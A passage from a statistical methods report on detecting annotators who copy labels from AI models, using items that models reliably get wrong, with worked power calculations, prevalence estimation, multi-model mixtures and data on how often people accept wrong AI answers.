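A threshold of five matches may be enough if the organiser already had a reason to check one particular annotator. In a group of 100 annotators who all work alone, it would wrongly flag about four. To keep the chance of any false flag in the group below 5%, the organiser needs a false-positive rate of at most 0.0005 per annotator, which requires a threshold of eight. That threshold catches most people who copy half the items, but it misses about seven in eight of those who copy a fifth.

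The next table keeps the false-positive rate at or below 0.0005 and varies the number of items and the comparison rate.

| Items | *p* | Matches needed | Power if *c* = 0.2 | Power if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 4 | 14% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 6 | 2% | 38% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 6 | 24% | 96% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 8 | 12% | 87% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 8 | 64% | over 99% |
| 40 | 0.10 | 12 | 34% | over 99% |

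Detecting occasional copying takes more items and better ones. Power changes in jumps because matches come in whole numbers. With 20 items and a *p* of 0.04, a threshold of five would catch 42%, instead of 24%, of people who copy a fifth of items. But its false-positive rate is 0.00096, nearly twice the limit.

### Weighting the items

When items differ in *p* or *r*, some matches are stronger evidence than others. The likelihood ratio takes this into account. For each item *i*, the organiser calculates μ*ᵢ* for the copying rate that the test is meant to detect, then multiplies together

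μ*ᵢ*/*pᵢ* for each match, and (1 − μ*ᵢ*)/(1 − *pᵢ*) for each item without a match.

These are the weights from the database formula, with *r* included. The organiser flags annotators whose product exceeds a threshold.

Suppose *p* is 0.02 for 10 of the 20 items and 0.18 for the other 10, so the average is still 0.10. For a copying rate of 0.2, a match multiplies the likelihood ratio by 9.8 on the first group and by 1.8 on the second. One possible threshold flags anyone who matches at least two of the rarer mistakes, one rarer mistake and at least four common ones, or at least seven common ones. This rule has a false-positive rate of 3.1% and catches 73% of those who copy a fifth of items. Flagging anyone with at least five matches of any kind has a higher false-positive rate, 3.7%, and catches only 63%.

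Which items should get the most weight depends on how much the annotator copies. The table compares the charger message with two other invented items. Its last two columns show how many items of each kind it takes for a copier's likelihood ratio to typically reach 1,000 (more exactly, for the ratio's logarithm to average log 1,000).

| Item | *p* | *r* | Match, if *c* = 0.2 | No match, if *c* = 0.2 | Items needed, *c* = 0.2 | Items needed, *c* = 1 |
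|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger message | 0.04 | 0.90 | × 5.3 | × 0.82 | 35 | 2.7 |
| Rare but unstable error | 0.02 | 0.60 | × 6.8 | × 0.88 | 45 | 4.1 |
| Stable but common error | 0.10 | 0.95 | × 2.7 | × 0.81 | 60 | 3.5 |

The stable error is more useful than the rare one for testing whether an annotator copies everything, because each failure to match is strong evidence that they don't. The rare error is more useful for detecting an occasional copier, who doesn't reproduce most of the model's mistakes. The evidence then comes mainly from matches that are hard to explain except by copying.

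*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published version of this test, designed for homework instead of annotation. The researchers subtly change the pictures in multiple-choice questions to make AI models give a wrong answer chosen in advance. On average, this worked on only 2% to 8% of the questions the models had originally answered correctly, depending on the question collection. When it worked, the wrong answer was usually stable.

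To measure *r*, the researchers asked each model each selected question 30 times and used the lower 95% confidence bound. With 30 wrong answers out of 30, this gives an *r* of about 0.905. For *p*, they asked five researchers how often students would choose the wrong answer, and used the highest estimate. They calculated that a 20-question assignment would detect at least 95% of students who copied throughout from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol, while flagging fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. When they set *p* to 0.5 for every question, the upper limit on the share of honest students flagged rose to about 2%. No students took the assignment, so all these figures depend on assumptions about how students would behave.

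Annotation needs a different way of choosing the threshold. Braun and colleagues require 95% power against students who copy every answer, then make the threshold as strict as that allows. With 20 items, a *p* of 0.10 and an *r* of 0.90, this approach would require 16 matches, and someone who copies half the items would reach that number less than 1% of the time. The approach can also cause many false flags. For GPT-5.4, which the researchers had not considered when designing the assignment, keeping the power at 95% meant a false-positive rate of about 26%. When a flag could affect annotators' pay or reputation, the organiser should fix the false-positive rate first and accept the resulting power.

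### Estimating the copied share of a dataset

To estimate how much copying a whole dataset contains, the organiser replaces μ with the observed share of matches and solves the formula for *c*:

*c* = (observed share of matches − *p*) / (*r* − *p*)

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it corrects the share of people who test positive for a disease to account for the test's errors. In labelling, a copied answer corresponds to having the disease, *r* to the test's sensitivity and *p* to its false-positive rate.

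Suppose 100 annotators each label 20 diagnostic items, and 280 of the 2,000 answers (14%) are matches. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison rate.

| *p* | Estimated share of copied labels |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0% |
| 0.12 | 2.6% |
| 0.14 | 0% |
| 0.16 | −2.7% |

When *p* is near 0.10, raising it by one percentage point lowers the estimate by about 1.2 points. A share can't be negative, so a clearly negative estimate is a warning sign. Edwards and colleagues explain that such estimates arise when the assumed error rates don't fit the observed share, perhaps because the rates came from people unlike those in the study. Small negative values can also occur by chance.

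A wrong *r* is less harmful. If the true *r* were 0.70 instead of 0.90, the estimate with a *p* of 0.10 would be 6.7% instead of 5%. This changes the size of the estimate but can't make it show copying where there is none, because the numerator doesn't contain *r*.

Collecting more answers from the annotators doesn't correct a wrong *p*. If the organiser treats *p* as exactly 0.10, and the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for *c* runs from 3.1% to 6.9%. With 200,000 answers and the same share of matches, it narrows to between 4.8% and 5.2%. If *p* is really 0.12, the correct estimate is 2.6%, which lies outside both intervals.

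The interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in *p* and *r*. Let *n* be the number of answers from annotators, *n*ₚ the number from unaided people and *n*ᵣ the number of queries to the model. The variance of the estimate is approximately

[μ(1 − μ)/*n* + (1 − *c*)²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*ₚ + *c*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*ᵣ] / (*r* − *p*)²

Suppose the organiser estimated *p* from 25 unaided people who each labelled all 20 items, and asked the model about each item 30 times. The interval for *c* then widens to between 1.3% and 8.7%. About 73% of the variance comes from *p*, 27% from the annotators' answers and almost none from *r*. Even with unlimited answers from the annotators, the interval would run from 1.9% to 8.1%.

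Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reach the same conclusion about using a language model to grade other models' answers. A model can grade a very large number of answers cheaply, and the width of the interval then depends only on the human-labelled sample that measures the grader's errors. They recommend measuring both error rates on a small pilot sample, then concentrating on whichever contributes more uncertainty. In the labelling example, nearly all the effort should go to the unaided people. The organiser should also avoid items with a small gap between *r* and *p*, because the gap is in the denominator and halving it doubles the effect of any error in the observed share of matches.

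A small comparison group can make a corrected estimate much less precise, as a medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test's false-positive rate came from only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and about four-fifths of the variance came from those 32 women.

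Even a larger group may be too small when the condition is rare. In an example from *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), 1.5% of people tested positive, and the false-positive rate was estimated from 371 people. Only one method gave a confidence interval that excluded zero for the true share of people with the condition.

A larger sample doesn't help if the comparison people differ from the annotators. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using error rates measured on one model's answers to correct another's scores without justification. A *p* taken from a different group of people also needs justification. Without it, it is better to report estimates for several plausible values of *p*, as in the table above, than a single estimate with a narrow interval.

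### When answers are not independent

All the calculations so far treat each answer as independent. But some annotators read more carefully than others, some read English as a second language, and some copy far more than others. One annotator's answers therefore tend to resemble one another more than they resemble other people's. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, and each person answers *k* items, the variance of the overall share of matches grows by a factor of

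1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

With 20 items each and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so the 2,000 answers provide about as much information as 690 independent ones. If the 25 unaided people's answers are equally correlated, the interval for *c* widens from (1.3%, 8.7%) to (−1.2%, 11.2%). This interval includes zero, so the excess of matches is no longer clear evidence of copying.

The effect on individual annotators is more serious. Suppose nobody copies, but personal comparison rates vary around an average of 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.095, which gives a correlation of 0.1. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for varying probabilities, 3.3% of annotators will make eight or more matches, compared with 0.04% in the binomial calculation. The test would wrongly flag about three people in 100, most of them poor readers. Even with a correlation of 0.02, the false-positive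 rate would be 0.35%.

Braun and colleagues argue that their design should limit this problem. They chose each wrong answer at random, so a tired or weak student has no particular reason to keep choosing the same wrong answers as the model. This reasoning doesn't apply to natural errors. If the model mislabels several messages because it overlooks a detail near the end, a hurried reader may mislabel the same messages for the same reason.

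The researchers recommend checking the assumption with complete sets of answers from the intended population. For annotation, this means counting each unaided person's matches across all 20 items, as well as looking at the average for each item. If 3 of 200 unaided people reach eight matches, a threshold of eight has a false-positive rate of around 1.5%, whatever the binomial formula gives. Confirming a rate as low as 0.0005 would take thousands of unaided people, so organisers will usually need a statistical model for the strictest thresholds.

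Answers to the same item can also be correlated. This matters when an item affects the two groups differently. For instance, annotators who know the shop's products may find one message easier and another harder than the comparison group does. An item that is equally difficult for both groups causes no problem, because the comparison group labels it too. Suppose the differences between the groups have a standard deviation of five percentage points across items. Averaged over 20 items, they leave a standard error of about 1.1 points in *p*, and so a margin of about 2.6 points on either side of the estimated *c*. Using 80 items would halve this margin, but hiring 10,000 more annotators to label the same 20 items would not reduce it.

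Psychologists have the same difficulty when participants respond to a set of pictures or words. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new items as well as new people, and that it often needs more items than the original study to have enough power.

A *crossed random-effects model* can account for both sources of correlation. It is called crossed because each person answers many items and many people answer each item. One version sets the log-odds of a match equal to

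overall level + group difference + person's tendency + item's tendency + item's own group difference

The group difference shows whether annotators match the AI model more often than unaided people do. The statistical model estimates how much the other terms vary and widens the margin of error accordingly. It can't estimate the variation between items well from only a few items, so more items are still needed.

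A *permutation test* needs fewer assumptions about how the answers vary. The organiser calculates the difference in the average number of matches between the 100 annotators and the 25 unaided people. A program then divides all 125 people at random into groups of 100 and 25 many thousands of times, recalculating the difference each time. The p-value is the share of these random divisions in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. Each person's answers stay together, which accounts for correlation within people, but the test assumes that the two groups would have given similar answers if nobody had copied. Assigning people at random to supervised or unsupervised work makes this assumption more plausible.

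A *bootstrap* can apply the same principle to give an interval for *c*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one when estimating how often pairs of peer reviews make similar points, as judged by a language model that is sometimes wrong. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program resamples whole papers, draws new values for the model's two error rates and recalculates the share of similar pairs, corrected for those errors. For annotation, the program would resample whole annotators and unaided people, and draw new values of *r* from the repeated queries. If items affect the two groups differently, it should resample items too. The bootstrap avoids the normal approximation in Rogan and Gladen's interval, which *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes as performing poorly.

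### Comparing people of similar skill

If the comparison group is more careful than the annotators, honest annotators will appear to copy the model. Test designers face a similar problem when they check whether a question is unfair to one group of examinees. A difference in the share of correct answers may reflect only a difference in ability, so test designers compare people from the two groups who have similar total scores. A question shows *differential item functioning* if people of equal ability in different groups have different chances of giving a particular answer.

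The *Mantel–Haenszel procedure* is a common way to make this comparison. In annotation, the organiser can divide people into levels by their accuracy on ordinary items, then compare annotators with unaided people at each level. The table shows invented results for one diagnostic item.

| Accuracy on ordinary items | Annotators who match | Unaided people who match |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2 of 50 (4%) | 6 of 150 (4%) |
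| Low | 30 of 150 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Everyone | 32 of 200 (16%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |

Annotators match twice as often overall, but only because more of them have low accuracy. At each level, the two groups match equally often.

The procedure combines the levels into a single odds ratio. At each level, let *A* be the number of annotators who match and *B* the number who don't, let *C* and *D* be the same numbers for unaided people, and let *T* be the total. The combined odds ratio is

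(sum of *AD*/*T*) / (sum of *BC*/*T*)

In the table, both sums are 7.44, so the ratio is 1 and there is no sign of copying. If 5 of the high-accuracy annotators and 45 of the low-accuracy ones had matched instead, the ratio would be about 1.9.

Copying can change the accuracy scores used for matching. A careless annotator who copies an accurate model will score well on ordinary items and be placed in the high-accuracy level, where the expected number of matches is low. This exaggerates the odds ratio but doesn't affect the false-positive rate, since it happens only if someone copies. The organiser can reduce the problem by measuring accuracy in a supervised session. Pooling all 20 items in one calculation would treat each person's answers as independent, so a combined test needs the permutation method or a model that allows for correlation.

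### Screening many annotators

The threshold of eight matches for 100 annotators comes from the Bonferroni correction. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Romero and colleagues applied to examination rooms, limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of flags that are wrong. Its threshold depends on how many annotators have unusual results.

With 20 items, a *p* of 0.10 and a limit of 5%, the method flags people with seven matches if at least five of the 100 annotators have seven or more. It flags people with six matches only if at least 23 have six or more. Chance alone would give seven or more matches to only about one in 400 honest annotators, so if five people in 100 have that many, most of them probably copied.

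Suppose 20 of the 100 annotators copy the model's labels on 30% of the items and the rest work alone. The Bonferroni threshold catches about 7 of the 20. The false-discovery method will usually lower the threshold to seven matches and catch about 11, but it also raises the expected number of honest annotators flagged from 0.03 to 0.2. If nobody copies, each method has at most a 5% chance of flagging anyone.

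Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense if a flag only leads to someone else relabeling the items, because a few unnecessary checks do little harm. Bonferroni is safer if a flag could lead to an accusation. But both methods rely on correct individual p-values. If honest annotators vary enough for 3.3% of them to reach eight matches, neither method will prevent those false flags.

### What a non-significant result rules out

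A result below the threshold doesn't show that an annotator worked alone. The organiser can calculate the largest copying rate that is still plausible by finding a 95% upper limit for μ and solving the formula for *c*. The limits below are for one annotator with 20 items, again assuming independent answers and known *p* and *r*.

| Matches out of 20 | 95% upper limit for *c* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
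| 2 | 23% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 7 | 57% |

The organiser would expect two matches from someone who never copies, but a person with two matches could also have copied more than a fifth of the items. Seven matches would not reach the strict threshold for 100 annotators, even though the person could have copied more than half of the items.

*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) shows how to report this kind of result. Topaz and Bahl analysed an economics course at Brown University in which 59 students averaged 95.7 out of 100 on a take-home midterm and 48.8 on a supervised final. The correlation between students' two scores was 0.06, and permutation tests found no detectable association. They also simulated classes in which innocent explanations, such as a harder final, accounted for the drop. The tests would have detected the association in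 those classes more than 90% of the time, so the result is evidence against an association of that size. Topaz and Bahl state that a weaker association is still possible.

For a whole dataset, suppose the annotators match on 10% of 2,000 answers, the same rate as the 25 unaided people, so the estimate of *c* is zero. The 95% upper limit on *c* would be 3.1% if the answers were independent, but it is 5.3% with a correlation of 0.1 within each person. The organiser can report that copying above about 5% is unlikely, but not that the labels are free of copying.

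Ruling out very low copying rates takes a much larger study. An 80% chance of detecting a copying rate of 1%, similar to the share of Prolific submissions for which Sehgal and colleagues found relevant ChatGPT output, would require about 2,500 annotators and 2,500 unaided people. This assumes 20 items per person, the same correlation and a one-sided false-positive rate of 5%. If every item were as good as the charger message, about 930 people in each group would be enough. Copying at a rate of 1% does little damage to a gold standard, so many organisers could settle for a smaller study that rules out a copying rate of 5%.

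## Annotators who use several models or follow them only sometimes

The calculations so far assume that an annotator uses only the target model and always submits its answer. But most of the ChatGPT users in Sehgal and colleagues' study also used another AI service, and people can read a model's answer and reject it. Both behaviors reduce the number of matches on items planted for one model.

### Match rates with more than one model

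With several models, the copying rate *c* splits into a share for each. Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ be the shares of items on which the annotator submits the answer of model 1, 2 or 3, and let *c*₀ be the share the annotator does alone. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ be the probabilities that each model gives the planted wrong answer. The probability of a match is then

μ = *c*₀*p* + *c*₁*r*₁ + *c*₂*r*₂ + *c*₃*r*₃

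The table applies this to annotators who take half their labels from AI models. The organiser has listed three models, A, B and C. Each model makes its own characteristic errors 90% of the time, and unaided people make them 10% of the time. If an error is characteristic only of A, every other model also makes it 10% of the time.

| Where half the labels come from | Match on an error specific to A | Match on an error that A, B and C share |
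|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C in equal parts | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| The majority answer of A, B and C | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| A model not on the list | 0.10 | Depends on the model |

If annotators use different models, a test for copying from model A detects only the people who use A. Suppose 15% of a dataset's labels come from models, a third of them each from A, B and C. If people who copy B or C make A's mistakes as often as people who work alone, the match rate on the items A gets wrong is 0.14, which gives an estimated copying rate of 5%. If B and C always answer those items correctly, the estimate falls below 4%, because people who copy them make A's mistakes less often than people who work alone.

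An annotator who asks all three models and takes the majority answer is the hardest to detect with items specific to one model, because B and C usually outvote A when A is wrong. If B and C are always right, this annotator matches A on only 5% of A's items, half as often as an unaided person. The labels still depend on AI, but they hide few of A's own errors and mostly hide the errors that the models share. If the models' answers are independent, at least two of the three give a shared wrong answer about 97% of the time, compared with 90% for one model alone.

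### Separate counts, a pooled count or shared errors

Braun and colleagues covered Claude, Gemini and GPT in one homework assignment by setting a separate block of questions for each. An organiser with room for 24 diagnostic items could similarly include eight for each of three models.

One approach is to count an annotator's matches with each model's mistakes separately and test the largest count. With three counts, the Bonferroni correction lowers a 5% false-positive limit to about 1.7% for each. An unaided person matches a model's mistakes on at least three of eight items 3.8% of the time and on at least four 0.5% of the time, so the threshold is four matches.

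The other option is to count matches across all 24 items. An unaided person matches on at least five items 8.5% of the time and on at least six 2.8% of the time, so the threshold is six.

Another design uses 24 items on which all three models give the same wrong answer. The next table compares the power of these designs for an annotator who takes half the labels from models.

| Items and threshold | False-positive rate | Copies one listed model | Switches equally among three | Takes the majority of three |
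|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight per model, largest count at least 4 | 1.5% | 64% | 25% | 4% |
| Eight per model, total at least 6 | 2.8% | 51% | 50% | 10% |
| 24 shared errors with *p* = 0.10, total at least 6 | 2.8% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 24 shared errors with *p* = 0.30, total at least 12 | 3.1% | 89% | 89% | 94% |

The largest count works better for an annotator who follows only one model, because the matches all fall on the same eight items. The pooled count includes 16 more items, which add mostly chance matches. The pooled count's power of 51% depends on the copied model making the other models' errors 10% of the time. If the copied model gets those items right, the power is only 33%.

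For someone who switches models, the pooled count is twice as powerful as the largest count. Such a person averages 5.6 matches, the same as someone who copies one model, but the matches are spread evenly over the three groups of items. An organiser who doesn't know which habit is more common loses less power by pooling than by relying on the largest count.

Testing on errors that all the listed models share gives much higher power, because all 24 items can detect copying from any of them. But people may often make these errors too, as the school-question data suggest, so the table's last row uses a *p* of 0.30. At that value, an honest annotator averages about seven matches instead of 2.4, and the power to detect someone who copies half the labels falls to 89%.

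That is still better than either design with model-specific items, but the difference is larger for occasional copying. Against someone who copies a fifth of the labels, shared errors have 62% power if *p* is 0.10 and 28% if it is 0.30. The largest count and the pooled count have about 14% and 15%. The loss of power from common mistakes is also clearer with stricter thresholds. If the organiser screens 100 annotators and limits the false-positive rate to 0.0005 for each, shared errors have 92% power against someone who copies half the labels from one model if *p* is 0.10, and 33% if it is 0.30. The largest count has 14% and the pooled count has 6%.

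Shared errors with a low *p* may be hard to find. Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 legal questions and found only 5 that every model failed. At that rate, an organiser would have to test nearly 1,500 questions to find 24 such items, before removing any faulty questions or errors that people also make. An organiser who needs only three models to fail should find more.

If several models make the same error, an annotator's matching label also can't show which model they used. The test doesn't need to identify the model, because its null hypothesis concerns only how unaided people answer. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) makes the same point about a test for machine-written text. The null hypothesis there is that people wrote every text, so the test's limit on false positives still holds when several models wrote the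 suspicious ones.

### Estimating a share for each model

Fixed counts suit some habits better than others. A *mixture likelihood* instead estimates how much each source contributed. Researchers already use this method for text, with two sources. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) treats each sentence in a collection of papers or peer reviews as coming from the distribution

(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*

where *P* describes human writing, *Q* describes writing by a language model, and α is the model's share. A program tries different values of α and keeps the one that makes the observed sentences most probable.

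For labels, the mixture needs a term for each model. On item *i*, let *H*ᵢ(*l*) be the share of unaided people who choose label *l*, and let *Q*ₖᵢ(*l*) be the probability that model *k* gives it. The annotator's label has the distribution

P(*L*ᵢ = *l*) = *c*₀*H*ᵢ(*l*) + *c*₁*Q*₁ᵢ(*l*) + *c*₂*Q*₂ᵢ(*l*) + *c*₃*Q*₃ᵢ(*l*)

The program takes the logarithm of this probability for each label the annotator gave, adds them up, and finds the shares that make the sum largest. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to one. Because the formula covers every possible label, it can use items where two models make different mistakes. If A calls a message "faulty product" and B calls it "delivery", the label "delivery" is evidence for B over A.

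To turn this into a test, the organiser compares the best fit with the fit when *c*₀ is one and every model's share is zero. These values are at the edge of their allowed range, so the usual chi-squared thresholds don't apply. The organiser can instead simulate many annotators who work alone and count how often chance improves the fit by as much.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the accuracy of the distributions behind them. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) applies the same two-source method to peer reviews and reports that it stayed accurate when the AI reviews for training and testing came from different prompts. That is encouraging for text, but a label can change completely when the order of the options changes.

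The human distribution may matter more. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) estimates AI use in academic writing twice for each group, defined by country and field, once with a human baseline pooled over all groups and once with the group's own. The difference between the estimates shows how much the choice of baseline matters. As a placebo check, the paper also applies the method to publications from 2021, before ChatGPT. An organiser with several groups of annotators could do the same with old labels.

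### When the shares cannot be told apart

Even with unlimited data, the mixture can't always separate the models. If two models give the same answers with the same probabilities on every item, the data determine only their combined share. Real models can come close to this, as the nearly identical pair from different companies in Kim and colleagues' data does. Shared items cause a similar problem. If A, B and C all have an *r* of 0.9 on all 24 items, we can estimate the total amount of copying from the matches, but not how it divides among the three models.

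Copying a combination of models can also look like copying a different model. Suppose model A gives the planted answer 90% of the time on the first 12 items and 10% of the time on the other 12, while model B does the reverse. Model C gives it half the time on every item. An annotator who copies A and B equally often has a 50% chance of giving the planted answer on each item, and so does one who copies only C. Counts of matches can't distinguish these two annotators, but the order of their labels might if the first annotator used A in the morning and B in the afternoon.

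Similarly, if a model gives every label as often as unaided people do, the mixture can't separate the model's share from the share of unaided work. In general, the shares can be identified only if any two different sets of shares predict different probabilities for at least one label on some item. With match counts alone, estimating three models' shares requires at least three groups of items on which the models behave differently.

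Similar models can be told apart in theory, but perhaps not in practice. Suppose models A and B each have 12 items, and each model gives the planted answer 90% of the time on its own items and 70% of the time on the other's. For one annotator who copies about half the labels, the combined share of A and B has a standard error of about 0.15. The difference between their shares has a standard error of about 1, which makes the estimate of that difference useless. With 100 such annotators and independent answers, the two standard errors fall to about 0.015 and 0.1. An organiser may therefore be able to tell how much of a dataset came from a family of models, but not which model any one annotator used.

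### Unlisted and updated models

A test for errors specific to models A, B and C can miss an annotator who copies some other model. If that model makes those errors no more often than people do, the test will flag the annotator no more often than it wrongly flags people who don't copy. Zhang and colleagues' conditioned score has a related weakness when the annotator copies a different model from the one the organiser uses.

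The test can still detect copying from an unlisted model if that model shares errors with a listed one, but its power depends on how many they share. If the unlisted model repeats half of the listed model's errors, the power against someone who copies half their labels from the unlisted model is 77% when *p* is 0.10 and 21% when *p* is 0.30. The models in Tieman and Markou's most similar example pair repeated about half of each other's errors.

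Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, give an example of how poorly a list of one model's errors can transfer to other models. They wrote six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because text on the internet seldom mentions such details. The model in their experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered them wrongly, but GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on five of the six. All three failed on the hardest question, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Even on that question, the errors may not match, because the models may have named different vehicles.

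An update can turn a listed model into an unlisted one. If it lowers *r* from 0.9 to 0.5 on the eight items for that model, the power of the largest count falls from 64% to 20%, and if *r* falls to 0.2, to 3%. Web search can have the same effect when the model erred because it lacked a fact that the search supplies. Search should matter less for the charger message, because the model misread a text that contains all the information.

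The organiser may not notice the change, because an outdated *r* also makes the estimated copying rate too low. The estimate becomes

estimated *c* = true *c* × (true *r* − *p*) / (assumed *r* − *p*)

If the organiser assumes *r* is 0.9 but it has fallen to 0.3, the estimated copying rate is a quarter of the true rate. If the update has corrected the error completely, people who copy make fewer mistakes than people who work alone, and the estimate is negative. An annotator who copies half the labels would then have an estimated copying rate of about −6%.

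The organiser has a partial remedy if they keep both the messages and the labels, as they do here. When another model comes under suspicion, they can ask it about the same messages and add it to the mixture. Selection won't inflate the new model's measured *r*, because the organiser chose the items for other models. But the threshold must allow for every model tried, and the organiser must query the version that annotators had at the time, which the company may have withdrawn.

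### How often people accept wrong answers

Even someone who uses the right model may not copy its errors. Braun and colleagues' test is for students who copy throughout much of an assignment, and they don't claim to detect anyone who consults a model on a few questions or overrules its mistakes.

Let *u* be the probability that an annotator consults the target model on a diagnostic item, and let *a* be the probability of accepting its wrong answer. Someone who rejects that answer submits a different one and so can't match. The chance of a match is

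μ = (1 − *u*)*p* + *u* × *r* × *a*

Experiments give very different values for *a*. In 2026 Shaw and Nave reported an experiment in which 359 people solved seven puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. Of these people, 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which was set at random to give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one. They consulted it on 53% of the items where it was set to be wrong, and followed its wrong answer on 80% of those.

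But people without the chatbot solved only 46% of the puzzles, so some participants who "followed" the wrong answer would have given it anyway. Accuracy with the faulty chatbot was 31.5%, or 14 percentage points lower. Since participants consulted it about half the time, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points on the items where they did. If they would otherwise have gotten 46% of those items right, they gave up about 59% of their correct answers. This figure is more relevant to diagnostic items, which most unaided people answer correctly.

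In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They followed 58% of the AI's wrong answers, while participants who got neither the bonus nor the feedback followed 80%. Because the same participants got both, we can't tell which made the difference.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model before answering again. One group's model argued for the wrong answer in the first four discussions. In the fifth, it persuaded people 48% of the time if they hadn't been told the correct answers, and 21% of the time if they had learned the correct answer after each discussion. These models argued their case for up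 to five minutes. In a further experiment, a bare statement of the model's answer, which is closer to what an annotator gets from a quick query, was much less persuasive.

People who decide for themselves first are harder to sway. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and judging whether a review is positive. When people's first answer was correct and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 80% of the time. They adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong.

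Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions are near the opposite extreme. Unaided people answered only about 27% of them correctly, so few could recognise a wrong answer. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, participants answered 7% correctly and declined to answer 1%, so they accepted the AI's wrong answer at most 92% of the time. This upper limit fell to 79% when they gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one. The true rates may be lower because participants probably came up with some of the wrong answers themselves.

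### What selective use does to power

The next table applies this range to an annotator who consults the target model on half the items. As before, *r* is 0.90 and *p* is 0.10. The largest count uses eight items per model, and the shared errors occur on all 24 items.

| Wrong answers accepted | Chance of a match | Copying rate the test would estimate | Power of the largest count | Power with 24 shared errors |
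|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 50% | 64% | over 99% |
| 80% | 0.41 | 39% | 43% | 97% |
| 60% | 0.32 | 28% | 24% | 83% |
| 48% | 0.27 | 21% | 14% | 65% |
| 20% | 0.14 | 5% | 2% | 11% |

An annotator who consults the model but checks every answer as carefully as the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets is almost undetectable with either design. Such an annotator could have an estimated copying rate of 5% and still have consulted the model on half the items.

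Annotators could fall outside this range in either direction. Diagnostic items are easier for people than puzzles or film trivia, so wrong answers are easier to spot. But someone who uses a model to save effort may not read the message at all, and would then accept nearly all of the model's answers, including errors that an attentive person would reject.

People also choose when to consult a model. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants asked for advice on 88% to 91% of very hard questions when nothing was at stake, and on 76% to 82% when they could win or lose money. Annotators have less reason to ask about an easy message. Suppose an annotator finds 30% of the shop's messages hard and consults a model on 80% of those but only 10% of the easy ones, which comes to 31% of all messages. If every diagnostic item looks easy, the annotator consults the model on only 10% of them, and a test would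 estimate a copying rate of at most 10%.

Model errors that an annotator rejects don't harm the gold standard, because they never reach the labels. A low count of copied errors is therefore partly good news if the annotator checks the model's answers carefully. It is less reassuring if the annotator consults the model only on hard messages, since the model's errors on those messages may still be entering the data. To check for this, the organiser can include diagnostic items that look hard but that most people solve when they try, such as a long message with several complaints, only one of which is unresolved.

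How much people use a model also varies greatly. In Shaw and Nave's experiment on time pressure, 170 of 485 participants consulted the chatbot at most once. Copying is easier to detect when it is concentrated in fewer annotators. If 100 annotators each copy a quarter of their labels from one listed model, the largest count flags about 20 of them. If 50 copy half their labels and the rest copy none, the total number of copied labels is the same, but the largest count flags about 32 of the 50.
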